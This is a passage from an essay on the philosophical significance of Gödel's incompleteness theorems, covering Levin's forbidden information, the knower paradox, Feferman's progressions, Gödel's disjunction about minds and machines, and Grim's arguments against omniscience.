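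The number of bits in the axioms is no better a measure of strength. A long list of equations n = n, for complicated numbers n, takes many bits to write down, but they all follow from the single axiom "x = x for all x". The remark about pounds is therefore false if taken literally, since this very short axiom implies sentences of any complexity.

An axiom can also be true, unprovable and almost useless. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) considers tossing a coin a million times and adding to PA the axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least 999,000. The chance that this axiom is false is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Shen estimates that PA cannot prove it. Repeating this a thousand times would add about a billion bits of axioms.

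But if such a procedure has a better chance of proving a particular sentence A than of adding a false axiom, PA already proves A. For a single round, suppose that A follows from the new axiom for more than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible strings. PA proves that the axiom is false for a smaller fraction than that, so the axiom is true for at least one of the strings that yield A, and A follows whichever one it is. The random axioms can probably make some proofs much shorter, but they don't lead to any new theorem chosen in advance.

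Well-chosen axioms of the same form are much stronger. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that one true axiom for each length, about a suitable string, is enough to prove every true sentence of the form "no number passes this mechanical test", including Con(PA). No algorithm can find those strings. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, concludes that these results do not rescue Chaitin's reading. Porter suggests the theorem instead shows that if we adopt a strong definition of randomness, we can no longer certify that a string is random.

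These objections do not affect Chaitin's theorem or his upper bound. They refute the claim that the number of bits in the axioms measures how much a theory can prove. How much it can prove depends on the information those bits encode.

### Levin's forbidden information

Leonid Levin, a computer scientist at Boston University, avoids this difficulty by measuring information about a particular target. *Forbidden Information* (2013) starts from a gap in the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. No algorithm can complete PA, but PA has many completions, and a task with many solutions may be possible without an algorithm. For example, no algorithm can produce long strings of high complexity, but anyone can produce them by flipping a coin. Levin describes an artificial theory that no algorithm can complete, but that random choices between pairs of axioms complete with 99% probability.

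Gödel hoped for a way around his theorem. He thought that mathematicians would keep recognizing new axioms as evident, that a machine could not imitate this, and that every clear yes-or-no question in mathematics might be solvable this way.

Levin's theorem concerns a universal program that takes strings as questions and, for each one, answers yes, answers no or runs forever. An answer sheet for length n gives a yes or no to every n-bit question and agrees with the program wherever the program answers. Any consistent completion of PA supplies such sheets, because if the program answers a question, PA proves that answer, and if it runs forever, the completion still contains either "the answer is yes" or its negation.

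Two strings share information if one program can print both in fewer bits than two separate programs would need, and the saving is the amount they share. Levin proved that every answer sheet for length n shares nearly n bits with roughly the first n digits of Ω, or of any other number whose digits are random but which a program can approximate from below.

The proof uses a program P that makes the sheets hard to guess. Every possible sheet gets a weight, larger for sheets with shorter descriptions, so that the weights add up to at most 1. P takes the n-bit questions in order and considers only the sheets that agree with its answers so far. When it finds that the sheets with a particular answer to the current question weigh more than 1/2ⁿ, it gives the opposite answer. Each answer therefore rules out sheets weighing more than 1/2ⁿ, so P can answer fewer than 2ⁿ questions. Since there are 2ⁿ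 questions, it waits forever at one of them.

The sheets that agree with all of P's answers then have a total weight of at most 2/2ⁿ, so each takes about n bits to describe. But a program given the question where P got stuck can find these sheets much more easily. The bits are therefore information about that question, which the digits of Ω determine. Since the universal program can simulate P, its answer sheets contain the same information.

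Guessing doesn't help, because a program that uses coin tosses has a chance of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ of producing a whole sheet. Levin and others have also proved that no algorithm, random process or combination of the two can significantly increase a string's information about a fixed target.

Levin uses this to argue for his Independence Postulate. Suppose n bits are enough to define one sequence mathematically, and k bits are enough to locate another in the physical world. According to the postulate, the two sequences share less than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. If so, all mathematical publications together contain little information about the sequence of all arithmetical truths, and nobody will ever find a complete answer sheet for large n.

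Levin acknowledges that the postulate is not a theorem and compares it to the principle that no engine can draw power from uniform heat. An elementary process that leaked such information, with no simpler explanation, would refute the postulate. It also applies only to settling all questions of a given length, so it contradicts Gödel's hope that mathematicians can settle every question but does not rule out their settling any particular one.

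### Too much information

On Singh and Parmar's account, true arithmetic is the extreme case of a system without knowledge, because it is complete and therefore has no informative sentences. On Levin's measure, it is at the opposite extreme. For every n, true arithmetic's answers to n-bit questions contain nearly n bits of information about Ω, more than any theory with recognisable axioms can provide once n is large enough.

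As with the lamps, Singh and Parmar count what remains to be learned, while Levin measures what the system supplies. The difference is easier to see in true arithmetic, because nobody can finish learning it. Every system of arithmetic that people can use is incomplete, as a defender of the claim could point out, but that is because the complete system contains more than anyone can obtain. That doesn't support the idea that a person who had the complete system would be without knowledge.

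### Describing the numbers and proving things about them

In one sense, we can write down all of arithmetic on a single page. Jaakko Hintikka, who named the scandal of deduction, distinguished deductive completeness from descriptive completeness. A theory is deductively complete if it proves or refutes every sentence, which is what "complete" has meant so far. A set of axioms is descriptively complete if its only models are the structures they are meant to describe. In *Gödel's Theorem*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes Hintikka as saying that Gödel's result does not directly concern descriptive completeness and "casts absolutely no shadow on the notion of truth".

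Dedekind's axioms are descriptively complete because their induction principle applies to every set of numbers, which rules out the extra elements of nonstandard models. Logicians call such axioms second-order, meaning that "for all" can range over sets of numbers as well as numbers.

All models of these axioms have the same structure, so every sentence of arithmetic is true in all of them or false in all of them. The arithmetical sentences that follow from the axioms are therefore exactly the true ones. But no proof system whose proofs an algorithm can check derives exactly these sentences, because an algorithm could then list all the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible. Second-order logic therefore has no complete rules of proof, whereas first-order logic does, by Gödel's completeness theorem.

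Dutilh Novaes (2014), in *Axiomatizations of arithmetic and the first-order/second-order divide*, discusses whether this trade-off is general, with axioms that have more power to describe having less power to prove. The real numbers fit the pattern. Tarski's theory of them is deductively complete but has models that are quite different from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic*, the axioms for the real numbers single them out if the least upper bound principle covers every set of numbers. No first-order theory can do this, because every first-order theory in an ordinary language that has an infinite model also has a countable one.

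Singh and Parmar's semantic completeness is closer to the descriptive kind, since it depends on which models remain and not on what anyone can prove. If we admit only the models of Dedekind's 1888 axioms, no sentence about the natural numbers has been informative since then. That includes Goodstein's theorem, which Goodstein proved in 1944.

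## A knower of arithmetic: what incompleteness means for knowledge itself

On the traditional account, someone knows a sentence if it is true, they believe it and they have good grounds for believing it. Goodstein's theorem, for example, was true before Goodstein proved it, but nobody knew it. Philosophers dispute whether these conditions are enough, but hardly anyone denies that knowledge requires truth. Gödel's theorems are about proof in a formal system, so they limit knowledge in this sense only if knowing is sufficiently like proving in such a system.

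### Proof in a system is not knowledge

Knowing a sentence guarantees that it is true, but proving it in a consistent theory does not. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, yet it proves a false sentence. Even when all of a theory's theorems are true, the theory cannot in general prove that they are. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only for sentences A that it proves anyway. In contrast, "if someone knows A, then A" holds for every sentence A because of what "know" means.

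People can also know sentences that a given theory does not prove. According to Raatikainen's *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, we have exactly as much reason to believe a theory's Gödel sentence as to believe that the theory is consistent. The evidence for consistency is overwhelming for PA, but for set theory with some of the largest cardinals added, it is only that the axioms seem to describe a coherent notion and nobody has derived a contradiction yet.

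Such evidence can mislead. W. V. Quine ended a 1940 logic book with a proof of Gödel's theorem for the book's own system. Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, which meant that its Gödel sentence was false.

A sentence that a theory leaves undecided may therefore still be knowable. To find a limit on knowledge itself, we need a theorem about knowing.

### The paradox of the knower

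David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved such a theorem in 1960, and Montague proved a simpler version in 1963. Add to the language of PA a new predicate K, where K(A) means that a certain knower knows the sentence A. As with provability, K applies to the code number of A. The diagonal lemma works for properties that involve K too, so there is a sentence D for which PA proves:

D if and only if not K(D).

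Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states Montague's result as follows. No consistent theory that contains PA satisfies both of these principles:

- **Truth:** for every sentence A, the theory proves "if K(A), then A".
- **Theorems:** whenever the theory proves A, it also proves K(A).

Suppose that K(D). Then D is true, by the truth principle. But D implies that the knower does not know D, which contradicts the supposition. So the knower does not know D, and by the equivalence D is true. We have proved D in the theory, so K(D) follows by the theorems principle, and the theory is inconsistent.

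D is the Gödel sentence with "known" in place of "provable in PA". The Gödel sentence causes no contradiction because provability in PA obeys the theorems principle but not the truth principle. A predicate that meant "true" would obey both, so *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test* (2014) treats Montague's result as a generalisation of the theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth.

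The theorems principle is demanding, since it credits the knower with everything the theory proves. Kaplan and Montague managed without it. They kept the truth principle and added two assumptions:

- **Self-trust:** for every A, the knower knows the sentence "if K(A), then A".
- **Consequences:** if PA proves "if A, then B" and the knower knows A, then the knower knows B.

This time we use a sentence E that is true exactly if the knower knows not-E. PA proves that the conditional "if K(not-E), then not-E" implies not-E, because if E were true, the knower would know not-E, and then not-E would be true as well. The knower knows the conditional by self-trust, and therefore knows not-E by the consequences assumption. This makes E true, but by the truth principle not-E is also true, which is a contradiction.

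The proof uses the consequences assumption for only one short inference, so it needs only a knower who can follow the last paragraph. It therefore still works if, as Gorbow remarks, our ordinary concept of knowledge hardly supports the idea that anyone knows every theorem of PA.

### What the paradox restricts

This is as close as logic comes to a theorem that knowledge must be incomplete. The first half of Montague's argument shows, using only the truth principle, that D is true and that the knower does not know it. So if a language can describe what someone knows and contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, it has a true sentence that this person does not know.

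The sentence D is about the knower. If K stands for what Anna knows, D is roughly "Anna does not know this sentence". Everyone else can follow the proof and know D. A paradox arises if Anna follows it too, since she then seems to know D, or if K stands for what anyone ever knows. The theorem does not identify any fact about numbers that Anna cannot know. Her ignorance of D follows from the fact that she knows only truths, and the theorem does not show that this ignorance plays any part in how she knows anything else.

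### Ways out

The remedies weaken different principles. One remedy divides knowledge into levels, as Tarski did with truth. A predicate K₀ applies only to sentences that do not mention knowledge, K₁ applies also to sentences containing K₀, and so on. D then becomes "the knower does not know D at level 0", which is true, and the knower can know it at level 1. This approach has the drawback Kripke found in Tarski's levels. People say "know" without choosing a level, and no sentence can state a principle about all levels.

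Other proposals restrict the theorems principle. In 1960 John Myhill let only purely arithmetical theorems count automatically as known. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) instead makes whether a theorem counts as known depend on the axioms it came from.

*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) considers weakening self-trust. A knower would still know only truths, but for some sentences it would not know that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. PA is in a similar position if all its theorems are true, since it cannot prove that they are. The difficulty is that anyone who understands the word "know" seems able to see that whatever is known is true.

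Gorbow keeps that principle but states it with a separate truth predicate, as the claim that every sentence an agent knows is true. His theory also keeps the theorems principle and lets agents draw consequences, and he proves it consistent. The contradiction disappears because the theory does not contain "A is true if and only if A" for every A, so one cannot always infer D from "D is true". This seems to me the repair that gives up the least, though it leaves unsolved the problem of truth that the liar sentence already raised.

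Gorbow also distinguishes the theorems principle from a stronger claim that sounds almost the same. The principle adds K(A) each time the theory proves some A, but it does not give the general sentence "every sentence this theory proves is known". If the theory proved that sentence, and also proved that nobody knows 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

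### Adding consistency again and again

Someone who accepts the axioms of PA as true has good grounds for accepting Con(PA), and so can move to a stronger theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom Con(Tₙ). We can then combine the axioms of all these theories into a theory T_ω, add Con(T_ω), and continue through the infinite ordinals. Turing studied such progressions in 1939.

To write down Con(T_ω) we need a description of the axioms of T_ω, and the same axioms have many descriptions. Turing used this freedom. Let A be any true sentence of the form "no number passes this test", where a machine can carry out the test. We describe a theory U by starting with PA and going through the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... in order. If n fails the test, we add Con(Tₙ). If n passes, we add Con(U) and stop. The description of U refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows.

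Since A is true, no number passes, and U has exactly the axioms of T_ω. If A were false, U would contain the axiom Con(U), so it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if Con(U), then A". The next theory in the progression adds Con(U) and therefore proves A.

In this way a progression proves any true sentence of that form at stage ω + 1, but this doesn't help anyone find out that A is true. We have grounds to believe that T_ω is consistent, but to apply them to Con(U) we must first know that U is T_ω, and we can't know that without knowing A.

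*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains how far the method goes. Each of Turing's own steps added to a theory T every sentence of the form "if T proves A, then A". Turing conjectured that these steps would eventually yield every arithmetical truth. Feferman refuted this in 1962, but he proved the conjecture for a stronger step, which adds, for each property the language can express, "for every x, if T proves that x has the property, then x has it". With that step, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of some progression.

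Pakhomov and his colleagues prove this by turning a sentence A into an ordering. If A is false, some infinite list of numbers is a counterexample to it. A machine can test the finite beginnings of such lists and discard those that fail. They order the surviving beginnings so that every extension comes before the beginning it extends. If A is false, every beginning of the counterexample survives, and its longer and longer beginnings form an endless descent. If A is true, the ordering has no endless descent. Repeating Feferman's step along the ordering, and then once more, gives a theory that proves induction along it, and A follows from that induction.

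The repetition can be trusted only if the ordering has no endless descent, that is, only if A is true. So here too, the choice of path already contains the truth that the theory seems to discover.

The paths can be surprisingly short. For a true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...", an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough, and for a true sentence with five alternating quantifiers, ω² + 1 is enough. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the length of the shortest path therefore does not measure the strength of a sentence, although it does reflect strength when the ordinals are described in the natural way.

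No single stage proves every arithmetical truth, because a machine could then list them all, which is impossible. But Feferman found infinite paths through the stages along which every arithmetical truth is eventually proved. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, and that Feferman stressed how little the result therefore tells us about knowledge. A person can go beyond any given system by reflecting on why they trust it, but the theorem does not determine which path to follow after that.

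### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, Gödel discussed whether the human mind can do what no machine can. He considered all the mathematical sentences that an idealised human mind could prove, given unlimited time and no mistakes. If no machine can list them, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine can, the first incompleteness theorem applies to its list, so some truth about numbers is missing from it and the mind could never prove that truth. Gödel concluded that either the mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions of equations. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that he allowed that both could be true.

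Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and thought that each half counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be reduced to the workings of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics is not merely our creation, since a creator would know everything about what it made. Gödel's hope that mathematicians could settle every question committed him to the first half, but according to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), he did not think he could prove it.

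The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, claimed they could prove that the mind is superior to any machine. They argued that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, we can see that its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that we can see only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To show that the sentence is true without this condition, we would have to be able to tell whether any given machine is consistent, and Quine's system shows that even logicians cannot always do so.

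*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's theorem about mechanical knowers. A machine "knows" the sentences it eventually prints, and its language includes arithmetic and the phrase "I know that". Suppose it prints only truths, including logic and the axioms of PA, and draws logical consequences from what it knows. Then it can know that everything it knows is true, or it can know which program it is, but not both.

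Suppose the machine knew both, and let e be the number of its program. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence about numbers that is true exactly if program e never prints it. If the sentence were false, the machine would print it and so know it, but everything the machine knows is true. So the sentence is true. The machine can follow this argument because it knows each premise, so it prints the sentence. That makes the sentence false, which is a contradiction.

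Alexander constructs machines of each permitted kind. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had similarly concluded in 1967 that, for all Gödel proved, a person may be a machine but unable to find out which one. Knowing that one's own knowledge is true is therefore not evidence that one is more than a machine.

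Koellner formalises the debate with axioms for truth, for provability in a system and for what the idealised mind can prove. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem in this framework. But Reinhardt and Carlson's results show that the framework cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine, though its axioms appear to include everything Lucas and his allies assumed. Gödel had hoped that a solution to paradoxes like the liar would supply the missing proof. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examines Penrose's later argument, which needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. Koellner gives a system for these notions in which the disjunction is still provable.

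Some critics reject the disjunction too. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, accepts only a purely mathematical version, which is that any set of arithmetical sentences either differs from the set of all truths or is not the set of theorems of any formal system. This follows because no algorithm lists all the truths. To apply it to us, one must assume that "everything humans can prove" picks out a definite set, and Avron sees no reason to think so. Mathematicians have disagreed for centuries about which proofs are valid, such as those that use completed infinities. Gödel also inferred from "no algorithm can do this" that no physical machine, such as a brain, can do it, which is a claim about the world, not a theorem.

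Avron is right that mathematics alone cannot establish anything about brains. But if there is a definite set of humanly provable sentences, and all of them are true, then one half or the other of Gödel's disjunction holds. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* finds no compelling evidence for either half. Gödel thought that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. Putnam thought it "quite incredible" that infinitely many irreducibly different principles could be evident to the human mind. Without them, some truths about numbers do not follow from evident axioms.

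Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, prefers a model in which human reasoning is a consistent system that cannot establish its own consistency, so anyone who reasons has to commit to it without proof. This fits ordinary practice fairly well, since mathematicians used arithmetic with confidence long before anyone asked for a proof that it was consistent.

### Is there a totality of truths to know?

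If there are absolutely unsolvable problems, humans cannot know everything. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), the philosopher Patrick Grim argued that no being could know everything. His argument relies more on Cantor than on Gödel.

Suppose there is a set of all truths. Each of its subsets gives a different truth, for example that "snow is white" belongs to that subset, or that it does not, so there are at least as many truths as subsets. But Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. However we pair members with subsets, we leave out the set of members that do not belong to the subset paired with them. So there is no set of all truths. Grim argued that what an omniscient being knew would be such a set, and that there can therefore be no omniscient being.

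In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993), Alvin Plantinga replied that we can say an omniscient being knows every true proposition without supposing that a set contains them all. Grim answered that logicians explain the word "every" in terms of a set it ranges over, and that he could restate the argument with properties in place of sets. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and nothing else, and pair each truth with a property of truths. The property of being a truth that lacks its paired property is not paired with any truth, so there are more such properties than truths. But there is a separate truth about each of these properties, so there must also be at least as many truths as properties, a contradiction.

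Plantinga then denied that the left-over property always exists. In some cases it would be the property of not applying to itself, which leads to a contradiction. He was surer that one can speak about all propositions than that such a property exists for every pairing. And if Grim were right, nobody could say that every proposition is either true or not true, a claim that has nothing to do with omniscience.

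Grim accepted the loss of such general laws. He also suggested that scare quotes could handle the objection that his own argument seems to speak of all propositions. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and calls Grim's argument self-referentially incoherent. I find Plantinga more convincing. Set theorists speak about all sets, although no set contains them all, and few conclude that such talk is meaningless.

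Whoever is right, the argument does not rule out a set of all arithmetical truths. Grim observes that it extends to a narrower kind of truth only if facts about which truths belong to which sets are themselves truths of that kind. Arithmetic does not meet this condition, because there are only as many sentences of arithmetic as natural numbers, but as many sets of such sentences as real numbers. Most of these sets therefore have no arithmetical sentence of their own.

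### The omniscient knower of arithmetic

Grim considers an ideal knower who draws every consequence of what she knows, by proofs from finitely many premises, and whose basic knowledge an algorithm can list. If she knows enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that there are arithmetical truths she does not know. As Grim puts it, such a knower "already knows too much to know everything". Adding some of these truths to her basic knowledge still leaves others unknown, as long as an algorithm can list the enlarged set.

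Trial and error does not avoid incompleteness either. In the 1970s R. G. Jeroslow studied systems that can withdraw axioms and rules as well as add them. Grim reports that if such a system settles down, stays consistent and draws all consequences, it still misses some true sentence of the form "no number passes this test".

But Grim does not think that Gödel's theorem rules out omniscience, because a knower need not be like this. Suppose she can complete infinitely long proofs, in which she may infer that every number has a property once she has proved it of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every arithmetical truth then has a proof. She can check an equation between particular numbers by calculation, prove a true "there is" sentence from one example, and prove a true "for all" sentence from all its instances. To prove the Gödel sentence of PA, she checks that 0 does not code a proof of it, that 1 does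 not, and so on through all the numbers. Rosser found in 1937 that a limited number of such inferences, up to ω², still leaves some sentences undecided, but with no limit the system is complete.

Grim objects that this system covers only arithmetic, and that systems for infinite sets would still be incomplete. The objection is fair if the system is meant to model a mind that knows everything, but not if it is meant to model one that knows arithmetic.

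She also avoids the paradox of the knower. Let K apply to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Then whatever she knows is true, and she knows every arithmetical consequence of what she knows. The sentence D, which is true if and only if she does not know it, contains the symbol K, so it is not a sentence of arithmetic. K therefore does not apply to D, which means that D is true and she does not know it at this level, but she still knows every fact about numbers. She can know D at the next level, when she thinks about her own knowledge.

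The outcome is different for a machine, because arithmetic can express "program e prints this sentence". D then becomes a sentence about numbers, and the machine fails to print an arithmetical truth. Similarly, any knower who knows only truths will miss an arithmetical truth if their knowledge can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, whether or not an algorithm can list it. No formula defines what the omniscient knower knows, so the diagonal lemma can't produce a sentence that this knower misses.

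Her beliefs are true, and she has a proof of each, so she meets the traditional conditions for knowledge. Yet if she admits only the ordinary numbers as a model, no sentence of arithmetic is informative for her in Singh and Parmar's sense. Whether any being could complete an infinite proof is a hard question that Gödel's theorems do not settle.

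## Limit, opportunity or precondition: the philosophical positions

Someone who could complete infinite proofs could decide every sentence of arithmetic. People have only finite proofs from axioms they can recognise, so every consistent theory of arithmetic they use leaves some sentences undecided. Some logicians and philosophers see this incompleteness as a limit on knowledge. Others think it limits only formal systems and has little to do with knowledge. Some welcome it because it means that mathematics will not run out of questions. Singh and Parmar hold that nobody could know anything without incompleteness.

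These views often conflate three claims: that incompleteness is unavoidable, that it is valuable, and that it is necessary for knowledge. Gödel proved that it is unavoidable under certain conditions. Whether it is valuable depends on what one wants from mathematics, and whether it is necessary for knowledge depends on what knowledge is. Every thermometer has some unavoidable error, for example, but that does not make the error valuable or necessary for knowing the temperature.

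### A limit on knowledge

The science journalist Natalie Wolchover put the question to several experts in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026). Jouko Väänänen, a logician at the universities of Helsinki and Amsterdam, called incompleteness an "unwelcome but unavoidable" fact of life. He attributes it to a trade-off between what a logic can express and what its users can prove. Propositional logic expresses little, but a machine can check any of its sentences. Second-order logic can single out the ordinary numbers, but it has no complete rules of proof. Väänänen compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle.

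The comparison is loose, because nobody has a way to measure the two quantities in logic, and a logic can sometimes gain expressive power without losing complete rules of proof. H. Jerome Keisler showed in 1970 that first-order logic still has such rules if we add the phrase "there are uncountably many". But one version of the trade-off is exact. Any logic that can single out the natural numbers with axioms a machine can recognise, as second-order logic can, lacks complete rules whose proofs a machine can check.

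Väänänen also finds it shocking that mathematics has no foundation that anyone can prove consistent and complete. This is shocking only to someone who expected such a foundation, as Hilbert did. Väänänen's other example of an unwelcome fact is that some numbers are irrational, which troubles hardly anyone now.

In Wolchover's column, Panu Raatikainen, a philosopher at Tampere University, describes a more specific loss. Since the ancient Greeks, people have thought that all the truths of a science should ideally follow from a few self-evident axioms. Gödel showed that this is impossible even for the whole numbers. Raatikainen concludes that mathematical truths range from facts beyond doubt to increasingly uncertain hypotheses. If the only proof of a sentence about numbers assumes that a very large cardinal exists, for instance, the proof makes us no more confident of the sentence than we are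 that the cardinal exists.

In an earlier paper, Raatikainen cites W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian on two philosophical views that Gödel's theorems refute. Rationalists believed that one could in principle establish every truth by self-evident steps from self-evident starting points. More cautious philosophers added observations to the starting points. Quine and Ullian credit Gödel with the insight that both were presumably wrong, even about elementary number theory.

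This argument assumes that an algorithm can list the axioms that are self-evident to us. Gödel hoped that this premise was false, but Feferman's work gives it some support. Feferman asked what someone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) ought to accept as a result. One of his answers uses progressions of ever stronger theories, but allows a step along an ordering only if an earlier theory has proved that the ordering has no infinite descending sequence. This condition prevents the choice of path from supplying the truth that the theory seems to establish.

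Raatikainen reports that Feferman later answered the question in two other ways, with equivalent results, and that one formal system can capture all the arithmetical sentences these answers yield. That system has its own Gödel sentence, which one could accept only for reasons that go beyond accepting PA. Set theory provides such reasons. So Feferman's results probably show how far a commitment to PA extends, but people can acquire new commitments, so their knowledge need not stop there.

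Stanley Jaki, a Benedictine priest and historian of science, had been applying the theorems to physics since 1966. At a conference in 1976, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann promised a final theory of fundamental particles within three months, or certainly within three years. In *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics*, Jaki recalls replying that Gell-Mann could never be sure the theory was final, because of Gödel's theorem. Gell-Mann apparently had not heard of Gödel. Jaki learned that within weeks Gell-Mann was telling an audience in Chicago that the theorem made a final theory impossible to formulate.

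Jaki thought this was wrong too. He argued that physicists might well find a theory that explains everything known, but could not show that it was necessarily true, because any serious physical theory contains arithmetic and therefore cannot prove its own consistency. This mattered to him for theological reasons. If a theory showed that the world could not have been otherwise, God would have had no choice in creating it.

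The argument's weak point is its assumption that we can know a theory is necessarily true only if the theory proves its own consistency. Most philosophers regard 2 + 2 = 4 as a necessary truth that we know, although PA cannot prove its own consistency. Nor would a consistency proof make a physical theory true, let alone necessary. Newton's theory of gravity makes some false predictions, and no proof about its mathematics could change that. Jaki adds that, apart from Gödel's theorems, some future discovery might overturn any theory, which is a good reason to doubt that physicists could ever know a theory was final.

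Barrow, in *Gödel and Physics*, sees no reason why incompleteness should hinder the search for the laws of nature. Physicists are looking for a pattern, perhaps a single symmetry, and the mathematics needed to describe it may belong to a complete theory such as Tarski's theory of the real numbers. Barrow expects the theorems to matter more for the consequences of the laws than for the laws themselves. For example, the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked for a general method of telling whether an equilibrium is stable, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, or unstable, like a needle balanced on its point. Francisco Doria and Newton da Costa proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. The undecidable cases involve very many forces at once, and Barrow knew of none that had come up in a real physical problem.

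### A limit on formal systems only

The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén examined a large number of such claims, many of them much wilder, in his book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). Feferman (2006), in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, recommends the book and adds an example from a bibliography of Christianity and mathematics, according to which theologians should take comfort when they fail to systematise revealed truth, since mathematicians cannot systematise all mathematical truth. Luminet (2008), in *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?*, mentions that the French writer Régis Debray applied the theorems to politics. Raatikainen quotes the writer Michael Guillen's view that one can accept an unprovable truth only "as an article of faith".

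Religions and political parties have no precisely defined language and no rules of proof, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to them. Guillen's claim fails for a different reason, since the evidence for PA's Gödel sentence is as good as the evidence that PA is consistent.

Franzén also made a subtler point that applies to real formal systems. The theorem guarantees an undecided sentence in the arithmetical part of a theory and implies nothing about the rest. Suppose we add to PA the axioms "A is on", "B is on", "C is on" and "D is on" from the world of four lamps. If PA is consistent, the combined theory leaves Con(PA) undecided, but it settles every question about the lamps. So a theory can be incomplete and still fully describe the thing we wanted to know about.

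Cosma Shalizi argues more broadly in *Gödel's Theorem* that the theorem is about deduction from axioms, which is only one of our sources of knowledge and not a very common one even in the sciences. A doctor, for example, does not derive a diagnosis from axioms. In Shalizi's view, Gödel established at most that there are some propositions about numbers that we cannot prove formally. Even this is too strong if it means that some proposition has no proof in any formal system.

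Shalizi is right about medicine, but his argument is weaker in number theory, where a proof is usually the only accepted ground for claiming to know a general fact. There the theorems have refuted whole accounts of how people know things, including the rationalists' account. Gödel attacked another of these accounts in a paper that he worked on in the 1950s and never published. It was held by members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers to which he had once belonged, who thought that mathematical truths only express conventions about the use of symbols and state no facts.

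Gödel replied that a mere convention about symbols must not settle a question of fact, such as whether it is raining. Inconsistent rules would settle every such question, because everything follows from a contradiction. So we can call the rules mere conventions only if we know they are consistent. By the second theorem, proving this requires mathematics that the rules do not contain, so the conventions do not account for all the mathematics we rely on. Raatikainen thinks this argument defeats the standard versions of the view, though scholars disagree about whether Rudolf Carnap's more sophisticated version survives.

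The theorems therefore have consequences for the theory of knowledge, even though they do not identify any fact that nobody can know. Franzén and Shalizi could accept this, since they argued against the claim that the theorems set a general limit on what people can find out.

### An opportunity

Emil Post, an American logician who had come close to Gödel's results in the early 1920s, drew an encouraging conclusion from them. In a 1944 paper on sets that a machine can list, he wrote that mathematical thinking is, and must remain, "essentially creative". He also gave a precise definition of a "creative set".

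Number all the computer programs, and let K be the set of numbers n for which program n halts on input n. A machine can list K by running every program n on input n side by side and writing down n when program n halts. No machine can list all the numbers outside K. Suppose a machine produces a list, possibly very short, that contains only numbers outside K. We write a program that takes a number as input, watches the list, and halts if that number appears. Let e be the number of this program.

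If e were on the list, program e would halt on input e, so e would belong to K and the list would contain an error. Therefore e is not on the list, and program e never halts on input e. So e is outside K but missing from the list. We can add e to the list and repeat the argument. Post called a set creative if a machine can list it and an algorithm can take any correct machine-made list of numbers outside the set and find another number outside it. If the list consists of the numbers n for which a theory proves "program n never halts on input n", the same argument gives a version of the first incompleteness theorem.

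Finding the missing number takes no creativity, since an algorithm can do it. But no algorithm can, in general, recognise which lists are correct, a task that corresponds to judging whether a theory is trustworthy. Post's conclusion about mathematical thinking therefore needs the further premise that people can keep finding new axioms they have good reason to trust. Without this premise, the theorem is compatible with the other half of Gödel's disjunction, that some problems are unsolvable for us.

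Rachael Alvir, a logician at the University of Waterloo, defends a similar optimism in Wolchover's column. She points out that Gödel said in 1931 that his sentences were undecidable only relative to one system. She thinks the theorems show that mathematics is "much wider and more powerful" than Hilbert's finitary methods. She does not think the continuum hypothesis is evidence that some questions have no answer, because mathematicians might still settle it with a new axiom, an infinite scheme of axioms or a different logic.

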